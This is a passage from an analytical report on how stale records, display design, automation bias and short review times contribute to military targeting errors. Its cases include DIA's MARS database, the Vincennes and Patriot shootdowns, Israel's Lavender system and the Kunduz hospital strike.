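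DIA began to develop the replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. The agency wanted MARS to take in much more data automatically, follow military units as they move and detect anomalies. GAO identified a number of risks in the plan, and three of them bear directly on whether the records would be right:

- Only certain organisations could write MIDB records in each subject area. DIA planned to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update a MARS record, and it was unclear how the agency would check the quality of these entries in good time.
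- The technology for automating the work was immature, and DIA might struggle to validate its algorithms in a way that analysts could understand.
- Older systems might need costly changes. The Joint Staff estimated that modernising three targeting systems to use everything planned for MARS would cost $155 million, though defence officials said that access to the existing MIDB data would require less.

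Opening the database to more authors could make its records both more up to date and less reliable. An analyst could record a base's closure as soon as they noticed it, but could also record a closure that never happened because they misread an image.

GAO made one recommendation, that DIA should have a full plan for consulting the organisations that would use MARS or supply its data. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, but the closure isn't evidence that DIA solved the problem of checking new records.

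MARS also fell behind schedule. In November 2023 DIA's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, expected it to reach initial capability in spring 2024 and full capability in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It reached initial capability in March 2024. That October, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reported that full operation was expected in 2026. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave the date as early 2026, when the agency also planned to retire MIDB.

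MARS is now in use. In an account of a DIA conference in August 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine describes it as the primary source of data on foreign weapons and military capabilities. The service also says that a "Common Intelligence Feed" combines MARS data with data from other agencies. Public accounts don't show whether MARS has reached full capability or whether DIA has switched MIDB off. While both run, an analyst may correct an entry in one and leave the old version in the other, unless DIA synchronizes them.

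The best public example of what MARS can do comes from Kathy Bukolt, who led its programme office. In AFCEA's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*, she said that analysts noticed inconsistent information about two facilities and traced it to a faulty source, whose error had spread through hundreds of records. MARS let them correct all the affected records 21 hours faster than MIDB would have. Bukolt couldn't say how the faulty information had got into MIDB or how long it had been there. She called the old system "a very manual process".

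Bukolt was promoting her own programme, but her story is credible partly because it reflects badly on the old database. The story also shows that replacing the software doesn't clean the data. According to ExecutiveGov, Berrier told an audience in 2023 that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools, so old mistakes would be carried over too unless someone found them. The agency's current director, Lieutenant General James Adams, said at the August conference that AI had cut analysts' searches from hours to minutes, but a faster search will still return outdated entries as readily as current ones.

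Intelligence is also still scattered across systems. In February 2026, when Adams took over the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence said it was "past time" to build a combined data system that could support targeting, according to AFCEA's *New Leader at the Defense Intelligence Agency*. Little seemed to have changed by September. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* (2026) reports that Greg Ryckman, a senior DIA official, complained that valuable intelligence sits in disconnected systems and that analytical tools don't always work together.

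### Bulldozers and the incentives behind bad entries

Target records are secret, so outsiders can't measure how many are wrong. The US military has published more about its ordinary data, including studies that show how bad entries arise.

Six Army captains who work on data and AI analysed 4,097 maintenance records, containing 196,516 observations, for a common bulldozer, the Caterpillar D7 (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, *Dirty Data*, 2026). About 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as an odometer reading that went down. The captains also give a figure of more than 82%, but they describe it once as the share of observations that were "useless", which they don't define, and later as the share of records with anomalous mileage. The 62% figure is therefore safer to quote.

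The captains also looked at a month of entries for mechanics' repair hours. More than half of the entries were 0.1 or 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes at most. Most entries for direct repair work were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several hours according to the Army's technical manuals. The captains think that soldiers often type in an arbitrary number to satisfy a daily reporting requirement.

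Averages can hide these errors. Suppose ten repairs each took four hours, but mechanics entered 0.1 hours for nine of them and, by mistake, 39.1 hours for the tenth. The average is still 4.0 hours, so a commander who sees only a summary would have no reason to doubt the records. Callahan and colleagues found a similar effect in the real data, where a few very high values balanced the many values near zero.

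The captains blame incentives instead of laziness. Accurate entries take time away from repairs and give mechanics almost nothing in return. The Army assesses commanders every quarter on the share of their mechanics' time spent on maintenance, with a standard of 50% for soldiers and 85% for civilians. This pressures units to complete the form, whether or not the numbers are true.

Their remedy is to make accurate data useful to the person who enters it. They point to an aviation platform that replaced paper training files. It fills in fields automatically and lets mechanics follow their own progress. The idea is sensible, but they give no error rates from before and after the change, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

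Bulldozer logs can't show how many target records are wrong, because specialists write target records and more depends on those records. But an analyst who confirms that a quiet site hasn't changed may benefit as little from the work as the mechanic does from keeping the log. A manager could make this worse by rewarding the number of records reviewed, which is easy to count, if nobody measures how many are right.

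### Advana and the connections between databases

Errors also enter when data moves between systems. Advana is a Pentagon-wide repository that collects data from 437 other systems for uses such as logistics and readiness. It is not a target database. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana's connections to the 387 systems that don't handle finance. It tested 20 controls, most across the whole repository and four on a sample of three systems, and found five ineffective.

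The Pentagon's AI office, which runs Advana, had connected 78 of the 387 systems to it without a data-sharing agreement, which sets out who must keep the data complete and correct. The office also hadn't set up general checks on whether incoming data was valid. When a transfer failed, Advana produced an error message but didn't automatically send it to the source system's owner. Owners could sign up for these alerts, but the office hadn't actively told them how, and at least one owner wasn't receiving them.

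The office told the auditors that it didn't think the federal standard required these controls for every source system, and that it was short of staff. The first explanation is weak because the Pentagon's own instruction has no exceptions. The office had also built validation checks for financial systems, so it knew how to build them.

The DoD Inspector General made 12 recommendations and considered 10 unresolved when the audit came out in May 2026. The Pentagon official who answered for the AI office had agreed with seven, but the auditors accepted only two of his answers as sufficient. He rejected general validation checks because he considered them the job of the source systems' owners. He also rejected a banner warning users that data might be wrong, although he acknowledged that the source systems contained inaccurate and incomplete data. A central office can't verify the facts in hundreds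 of systems, but the banner wouldn't have required that. Without a warning, users who don't know about the errors may trust the data more than its managers do.

The auditors didn't test whether the data in Advana or its sources was correct, so the audit gives no error rate. Senior leaders' staff identified few cases in which the leaders routinely used Advana's non-financial data. The findings may matter more in future because, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon plans to separate Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform for combat and intelligence work.

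Even the validation checks that the auditors wanted would miss many dangerous errors. They test whether an entry has the right format, length and range of values, so they would reject a latitude of 95°, which doesn't exist, but accept "barracks" as the description of a clinic.

### Whether software can find stale records

A more ambitious check would compare a record with other evidence about the same place. Software could look for a barracks whose address also appears in a list of clinics, or one where satellite images no longer show any military vehicles. DIA has wanted something like this for years. GAO reports that early workshops produced a requirement for MARS to show a facility's operating patterns over time, so users could learn what was normal there. LB.ua's *СЗРУ* (2026) reports that Adams more recently included automated checking of open-source data among six technical tasks for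 US military intelligence. Neither account gives test results.

Such a check would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of stale records but also flags 10% of good ones. Among 10,000 records that nobody has checked for seven years, about 1,300 are stale at the 2% rate of change. The software flags 1,040 of these and 870 good ones, so its precision is about 54%. Among 10,000 records that are only a year old, 200 are stale. The software flags 160 of these and 980 good ones, so its precision is about 14%. An agency with few analysts would do best to start with its oldest records, and to find them it needs a reliable date for each record's last real check.

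The seven-year-old batch would still contain 260 stale records that the software didn't flag. Stamping them as "verified" would make them look more trustworthy, and they might wait years for another review. The software should therefore not change the date of the last human check when it finds no conflict.

It also needs sources that don't share the error. In Belgrade, software that compared the military databases with one another would have found that they agreed. A current diplomatic directory from outside them might have exposed the mistake. But public sources can also be wrong. Online maps go out of date, and an army could list a barracks as a clinic to protect it. When sources conflict, the software should therefore send the record to an analyst instead of changing it automatically.

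Merging databases can remove the conflicts that such software looks for. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and delivers military supplies, is moving towards a "single authoritative source of data", its chief information officer says in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). This saves users from choosing between contradictory entries. But the faulty source in MIDB was discovered because information about two facilities didn't match. If software had kept one version and deleted the other, analysts might never have noticed the fault. A merged database can avoid this by keeping every original report, with its source and date, behind the single entry that users see.

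Automated checks miss changes that leave no trace in the data they compare. If a clinic moves into an empty barracks without a new sign, a public listing or a visible change in the traffic outside, the record will still list the building as a barracks and pass every check, and only someone with local knowledge could correct it.

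## Operator workflow: displays, defaults and time for review

A strike can go wrong even when every sensor and record is accurate, because the person deciding may miss the relevant item, misread it or have no time to check it. These risks depend on the operator workflow, which also affects whether anyone notices bad data. An analyst would probably question a barracks entry that nobody had checked for seven years, but only if the screen showed the date of the last check.

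A screen can't show everything, so its designers choose what users see first, what takes an extra click and what never appears. They also choose the defaults, which determine what happens when nobody acts. If a reviewer hasn't opened an entry on a target list by the deadline, for example, the system will hold the entry or approve it, depending on the default. If it approves the entry, the log may look the same as if someone had studied it.

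Alerts are meant to make reviewers stop and check, but people can learn to dismiss them. Suppose software attaches a warning to 300 of 1,000 proposed targets, and only 15 of the warnings are right. A reviewer who closes every warning unread will be right in 95% of those cases and finish early, but will let through all 15 errors that the software correctly flagged.

People ignore correct alerts too. Investigators of the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that made the alerts more prominent. Four months later the US road-safety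 regulator opened a new investigation, which also covered the update.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's combat system, Aegis, show that the airliner was climbing all along. Aegis used older automation without machine learning.

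The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The investigators belonged to the armed forces that fired the missiles, and they cleared the crew of negligence, so their judgements deserve some caution. Their factual findings are more reliable, because they compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes minute by minute and published the contradictions.

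| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by members of the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The transponder mistake probably began with a manual setting. One sailor had a separate display that showed transponder replies from whatever distance he chose. He set it to the distance of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which both airliners and fighters used, and from which Flight 655 had just taken off. The setting didn't follow the aircraft as it flew away, so he had to keep adjusting it by hand. The investigators think he may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft at the airfield. He announced an F-14, and another crew member added that unconfirmed label to the aircraft's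 track on the large screens the crew shared.

The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but they couldn't show its altitude in real time, so officers had to check a small readout on their own consoles. In the last minutes, the sailor who relayed information about air contacts repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own readout would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led him to fit new information to the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air defence also had a readout in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking it and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

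A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131. The investigation's timeline shows that 4474 soon belonged to another aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. It also shows that an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. Anyone who looked up that number would have read the wrong aircraft's data, which would explain the reported speed of 445 knots. It explains the reported altitude less well, because the other aircraft was then at 11,900 feet.

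A large screen also showed the route misleadingly, drawing the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line slightly west of its true centre. Captain Will Rogers treated the aircraft's position, three or four miles off the centreline, as a sign that it might not be an airliner. He relied partly on the drawing and partly on having noticed that airliners usually kept close to the centre.

The crew had entered the airliner from the start under the default classification, "unidentified assumed hostile". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. The aircraft needed to identify itself to change that, but it didn't answer the ship's radio warnings. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the crew had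 no set procedure for testing the objection.

Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. He saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship. Some of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca.

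The reviewing officers disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty's view seems more likely, since Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter, and more contrary evidence might have delayed him again.

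Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. Some later accounts simplify the case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, for example, contradict Crowe by writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The system held the correct altitude and transponder mode, but the crew still had to interpret these figures, and they misread them or didn't look at them. This points towards better displays more than towards greater trust in machines.

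### Agreement between reviewers

Three other crew members backed the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it wasn't clear whether they had reached this conclusion independently.

Suppose that four people review every proposed target and each of them misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same error is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

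If four reviewers all rely on the same record, they'll tend to miss the same errors, and together they'll miss about 20% of them. If 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, these reviewers would let about ten of the 50 through, while four independent reviewers would almost always catch them all.

Even a small blind spot shared by all the reviewers undoes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose each reviewer still misses 20% of the errors, but a quarter of those misses, or 5% of all errors, are invisible to every reviewer because they all use the same faulty record. Four reviewers will catch nearly all the other errors, so together they miss about 5.1%, roughly thirty times as many as if their misses were independent. Adding a fifth reviewer would hardly lower that figure, but getting a new photograph might.

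An investigator can't tell which case applies from a form with four signatures. They would also need to know what each person looked at and whether the later reviewers could see the earlier approvals.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. One was the British Tornado described earlier, lost in March. The other was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, which two Patriot missiles hit on 2 April, according to The Register (2004). The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

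Patriot can run in several modes. In manual mode, operators work out what each track is from its speed, position, transponder reply and radio emissions. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks the threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that automatic mode was the default in the Army's 2002 guidance.

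In at least some of the shootdowns, however, a person made the final decision. The same study reports that the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Little on the screen would have led the operator to doubt the identification. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, and a missile icon looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

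Training had the same effect. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill in keeping track of other aircraft had declined.

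Such a design makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew may have seconds to respond. But the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms, and a crew that fired at every target classified as a missile would be firing at friendly aircraft almost a third of the time. The actual record was somewhat better. The Defense Science Board describes nine engagements of missiles and two of friendly aircraft.

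The workflow was only part of the cause. The board found that the coded transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be nearly cut off from the rest of the air-defence network. The Register's account of the British findings on the Tornado also says that the aircraft's transponder system failed and that the US troops were inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise it. Correct identification data would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew trained to question the icon might also have saved it.

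The Navy ran Aegis differently from how the Army ran Patriot, although the systems have similar modes. Several sailors help identify each track, and their training warns them that the transponder equipment can fail. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army favoured the machine's judgement and the Navy favoured people's, and that each approach led to disaster. The comparison rests on very few accidents, in different wars, so it can't show which policy is safer. The difference was also narrower than it looks. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, still told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short.

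### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews' readiness to accept the computer's answer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine doesn't flag (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Researchers need experiments to measure how common these tendencies are, because accident investigations leave out the thousands of times an operator accepted a correct answer. The largest military experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time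 limit, then ten test rounds in which parts of each aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.

After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their minds, though some rounds included no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

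People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that more knowledge corrects this. They also found that people switched more when the task was harder.

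Much of the advice was right, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have given them 50%. It makes sense for people who can hardly do a task to take advice from someone who can. The study therefore gives clearer evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

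In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information for a correct answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

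Those percentages look low because they include the rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences in background, they estimated that the cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging if the description of the testing is true, but a unit that relies on test reports in the same way might be misled by an overconfident one.

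The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. It describes these as cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 1,592 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds expected to include any AI advice at all. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine, that number is about 1,560. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so the participant had nothing to change. If so, they greatly overstate aversion to AI advice.

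Other differences weaken the comparison between the groups. The researchers tested the public in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although they still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. It is unclear whether West Point's training made the difference or the academy selects more careful people. The test also covered only errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call for similar experiments with sergeants, officers later in their careers and other branches of the armed forces, whose behaviour remains largely untested.

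Better software can make the problem worse. The same study cites a 2016 review which found that people commit more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector is wrong 10% of the time and an alert reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If an improved version is wrong only 5% of the time, but the reviewer relaxes and catches half of its mistakes, 2.5% of the final decisions are wrong. A big enough improvement in the detector would outweigh the lost attention, but a buyer who tests the detector alone wouldn't notice the loss.

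People can also trust faulty software when they aren't under time pressure. The UK Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because faulty accounting software showed money missing. The cases involved no AI, and officials had far longer than seven seconds to consider whether hundreds of managers had really stolen money.

### Time for each case and Israel's Lavender

Review time is a matter of simple division. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours without a break and must get through 1,000 targets. They have

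20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes for each target.

If two people must check every target, each has 7.2 minutes per target. If new software finds 3,000 targets and the staff stays the same, even a single reviewer has only 4.8 minutes per target. With 1,000 targets and one reviewer for each, reviewers could take five minutes on each of 900 simple cases, which would leave 99 minutes for each of the 100 difficult ones. That works only if they can recognise the difficult cases in advance, and a case with an outdated record often looks simple.

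Software like the Maven Smart System is attractive partly because it needs so few people. In tests before 2026, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 20 staff from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 must have done support work that software can safely replace. Some probably also noticed mistakes, even if checking wasn't their official job, and a comparison of speed and output would not count what they caught.

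The most disputed example of hurried review is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, *Lavender*, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the system marked people suspected of belonging to the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

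Abraham reports that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In the extracts in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The military reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's choices were wrong.

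If those figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. The check the source describes could have removed very few of them. For example, if ten of every 100 marked people are mistakes and one of the ten is a woman, the reviewer rejects her and approves the other 99, of whom nine, or 9.1%, are still mistakes. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at something else, such as the intelligence behind the choice.

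The 10% error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Lavender reportedly sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. If the people who measured the error rate counted these as correct, more than 10% of those marked weren't fighters. "Operative" is a much vaguer label than "tank", and the published extracts don't explain how anyone determined who was an operative.

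The Israeli military disputes the account. It said that the computer-generated data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes that the military didn't deny Lavender's existence. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

Little independent evidence is public. The Guardian also covered the story, but Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the two reports don't confirm each other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin judge that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post article from December 2024. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

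Their correction about the 20 seconds would shift the fault without removing it. A commander who sets the threshold for sending a name forward is making a workflow decision that affects every case. Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 10,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and a looser one produces 30,000, of which 12% are wrong. The looser threshold gives reviewers 3,600 wrong names instead of 500 and triples their work. The public evidence doesn't establish what thresholds Israel used or how long a typical review took.

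### Remedies and what they cost

A forced re-check requires users to consult a source before they can continue. Crowe recommended a similar check after the Vincennes case. He wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, especially when they arrived just before the captain might fire. The officer could have confirmed such a report with one look at his console.

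Some evidence supports this kind of remedy. A 2025 research review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations attached to the output were less reliable, and those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

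Re-checks take time, though. If each one takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need about 167 of the 240 working hours that the 20 reviewers have in a day. Reviewers can also start to do re-checks mechanically. They may tick a box to say they have looked at a recent image when they haven't, but pretending is harder if they must enter the image's date and describe what it shows.

Commanders can also appoint one reviewer to argue against each target, which makes it easier for a junior person to object. On the Vincennes, an officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial got only a raised hand in reply, and this role might have got him a fuller response. But if the appointed critic has only the record that everyone else has read, he'll share their blind spot. His colleagues may also stop listening to a critic who has to object every time. The role is most useful when the critic can see different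 evidence and can pause a case until somebody answers a specific question.

Displaying the age of data adds almost no work for reviewers. It would help with stored records and delayed position reports, though not in a case like the Vincennes, where the data was live. The display should emphasise unusual cases, because reviewers will soon ignore a red label for old information if 70% of the entries carry it.

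*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the main risks arise in design and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time forces receive a system. The Patriot case only partly supports this. The Defense Science Board wanted new software and displays, which take years. But it also wanted new training, and an army can change a default mode by order.

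Developers and users may also misunderstand each other. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier Patriot failure, from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't hurry to deliver it because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer without restarting it for long enough to matter. The specialists might have corrected that assumption by visiting a battery, though a better display wouldn't have helped.

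People also make mistakes without these systems, as their defenders point out. The Belgrade bombing involved no AI, the crew of the Vincennes misreported data that their machine had recorded correctly, and ordinary people in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds did little better than guess. But a fair comparison would give the same cases to people working alone and to people working with the system, and count both groups' errors. It would also have to consider how errors spread, because a screen that omits altitude can mislead every crew that uses it, while a tired officer's misreading is a single error.

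The right default also depends on how much harm a delay could do. If a Patriot crew hesitates, a missile may hit the people the crew is protecting. In 2003, none of the nine missiles that Patriot batteries engaged did any damage. A planned strike on a building can often wait a day, which leaves time to send someone a new photograph and ask what the building is now.

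## Handoffs of responsibility

Somebody has to request that photograph, somebody has to look at it, and somebody has to correct the record if the building has changed. Information can be lost at each handoff even when both sides do their own work well.

Handoffs in military AI fall into four kinds. The examples are invented.

- Between machine and person: a detector marks a building as a barracks with low confidence, but the screen shows only the label. The analyst treats a guess as a finding.
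- Between shifts or units: the night shift knows that one drone's camera is misaligned and goes off duty without telling the day shift, which trusts the drone's coordinates.
- Between agencies: one agency photographs a site, another maintains its record, and an air force plans strikes from that record. The photographers notice a new playground, but nobody has asked them to report changes of use.
- Between vendor and user: a company retrains a detector, and the new version mistakes fuel tankers for missile launchers more often. The company announces a higher overall score and doesn't mention the tankers.

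The boundary between vendor and user is often the least clear, because a contract may not specify who checks the data, who decides when to retrain a model, and who must report changes to whom. This boundary also matters in the Minab case, where Palantir has commented on the data behind the strike.

### Cause, role and law

Responsibility for an accident can mean different things. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. Role responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of preventing it. Legal responsibility belongs to whoever a court or a military authority may punish or order to pay.

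These often come apart. In the invented case below, an air force bombs a clinic that its records describe as a barracks.

| Person | Contribution to the strike | Assigned job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographer | Took a correct picture of the barracks six years ago | Photograph sites on request |
| Record keeper | Filed the picture and left the entry unchanged | File whatever arrives |
| Analyst | Linked new drone video to the old entry | Match video to existing entries |
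| Reviewer | Confirmed that a barracks was a lawful target | Compare the description with the rules |
| Commander | Approved the strike | Decide on the file as presented |

All five people in the table did their assigned jobs, though any of the last four could have prevented the strike by asking how old the information was. An investigator who looks only for neglected duties will therefore clear all five, even though each contributed to the error and could be accused on that basis. The more useful finding is that whoever divided up the work never assigned anyone to recheck old entries.

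Legal responsibility is usually narrower still, because punishment normally requires an identifiable person who acted intentionally or at least carelessly.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). No AI was involved. The crew was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, and meant to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. US Central Command set out the military's findings in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

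MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to several US officials, and the military had entered them correctly in its no-strike database, but the crew had no ready access to it. General Joseph Votel, CENTCOM's commander, said the aircraft had taken off at short notice without the data loaded into its systems, according to Talking Points Memo's *US General*.

Then the aircraft's data link failed. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew had coordinates for the intended target, but the aircraft's fire-control system placed those coordinates in an open field. The crew then turned to a spoken description of the target, which had come from Afghan troops through the US ground commander, and matched it to the nearest large building, which was the hospital. CENTCOM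 says the hospital generally fitted the description.

According to Campbell, about a minute before firing, the crew gave its headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. This gave staff there one more chance to catch the mistake. They had the no-strike list and knew the hospital's coordinates, but they didn't notice that the two locations matched. The crew lacked this information and had no way of knowing that nobody had compared the locations.

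Warnings from MSF staff also had to pass through several levels of command to reach the special forces commander on the ground. By the military's timeline, the crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19. The commander realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38, so 19 of its 30 minutes came after the first call. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour (Texas Public Radio, 2016).

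Each person who relays a message inevitably adds some delay and may fail to pass it on. If five people each forward a warning correctly 90% of the time, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the end of the chain. If each also takes three minutes to understand it and find the next person, it arrives 15 minutes late. A direct line from the hospital to someone who could stop the aircraft would have avoided most of this delay and risk.

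The military identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Campbell concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that this didn't amount to a war crime, a term CENTCOM says is typically reserved for intentional acts. The penalties included letters of reprimand, retraining and removal from command. Eckel (2016) reports in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that nobody faced a court martial and that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry.

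In U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), Campbell also decided which findings would stand. He approved three paragraphs of the general findings and parts of two others, and rejected the rest as "unrelated to the proximate cause", meaning the cause closest to the strike. Campbell headed the force under investigation. His standard may have been a fair way to remove irrelevant material, but it could also exclude faults higher up the chain of command, which tend to be further from the moment of firing.

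He recommended a targeting procedure that would explain the use of the no-strike list and specify which command was responsible for "key inputs and follow on analysis".

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The Gettysburg used a later version of Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes had carried. Public accounts of the Navy's investigation don't attribute the errors to AI.

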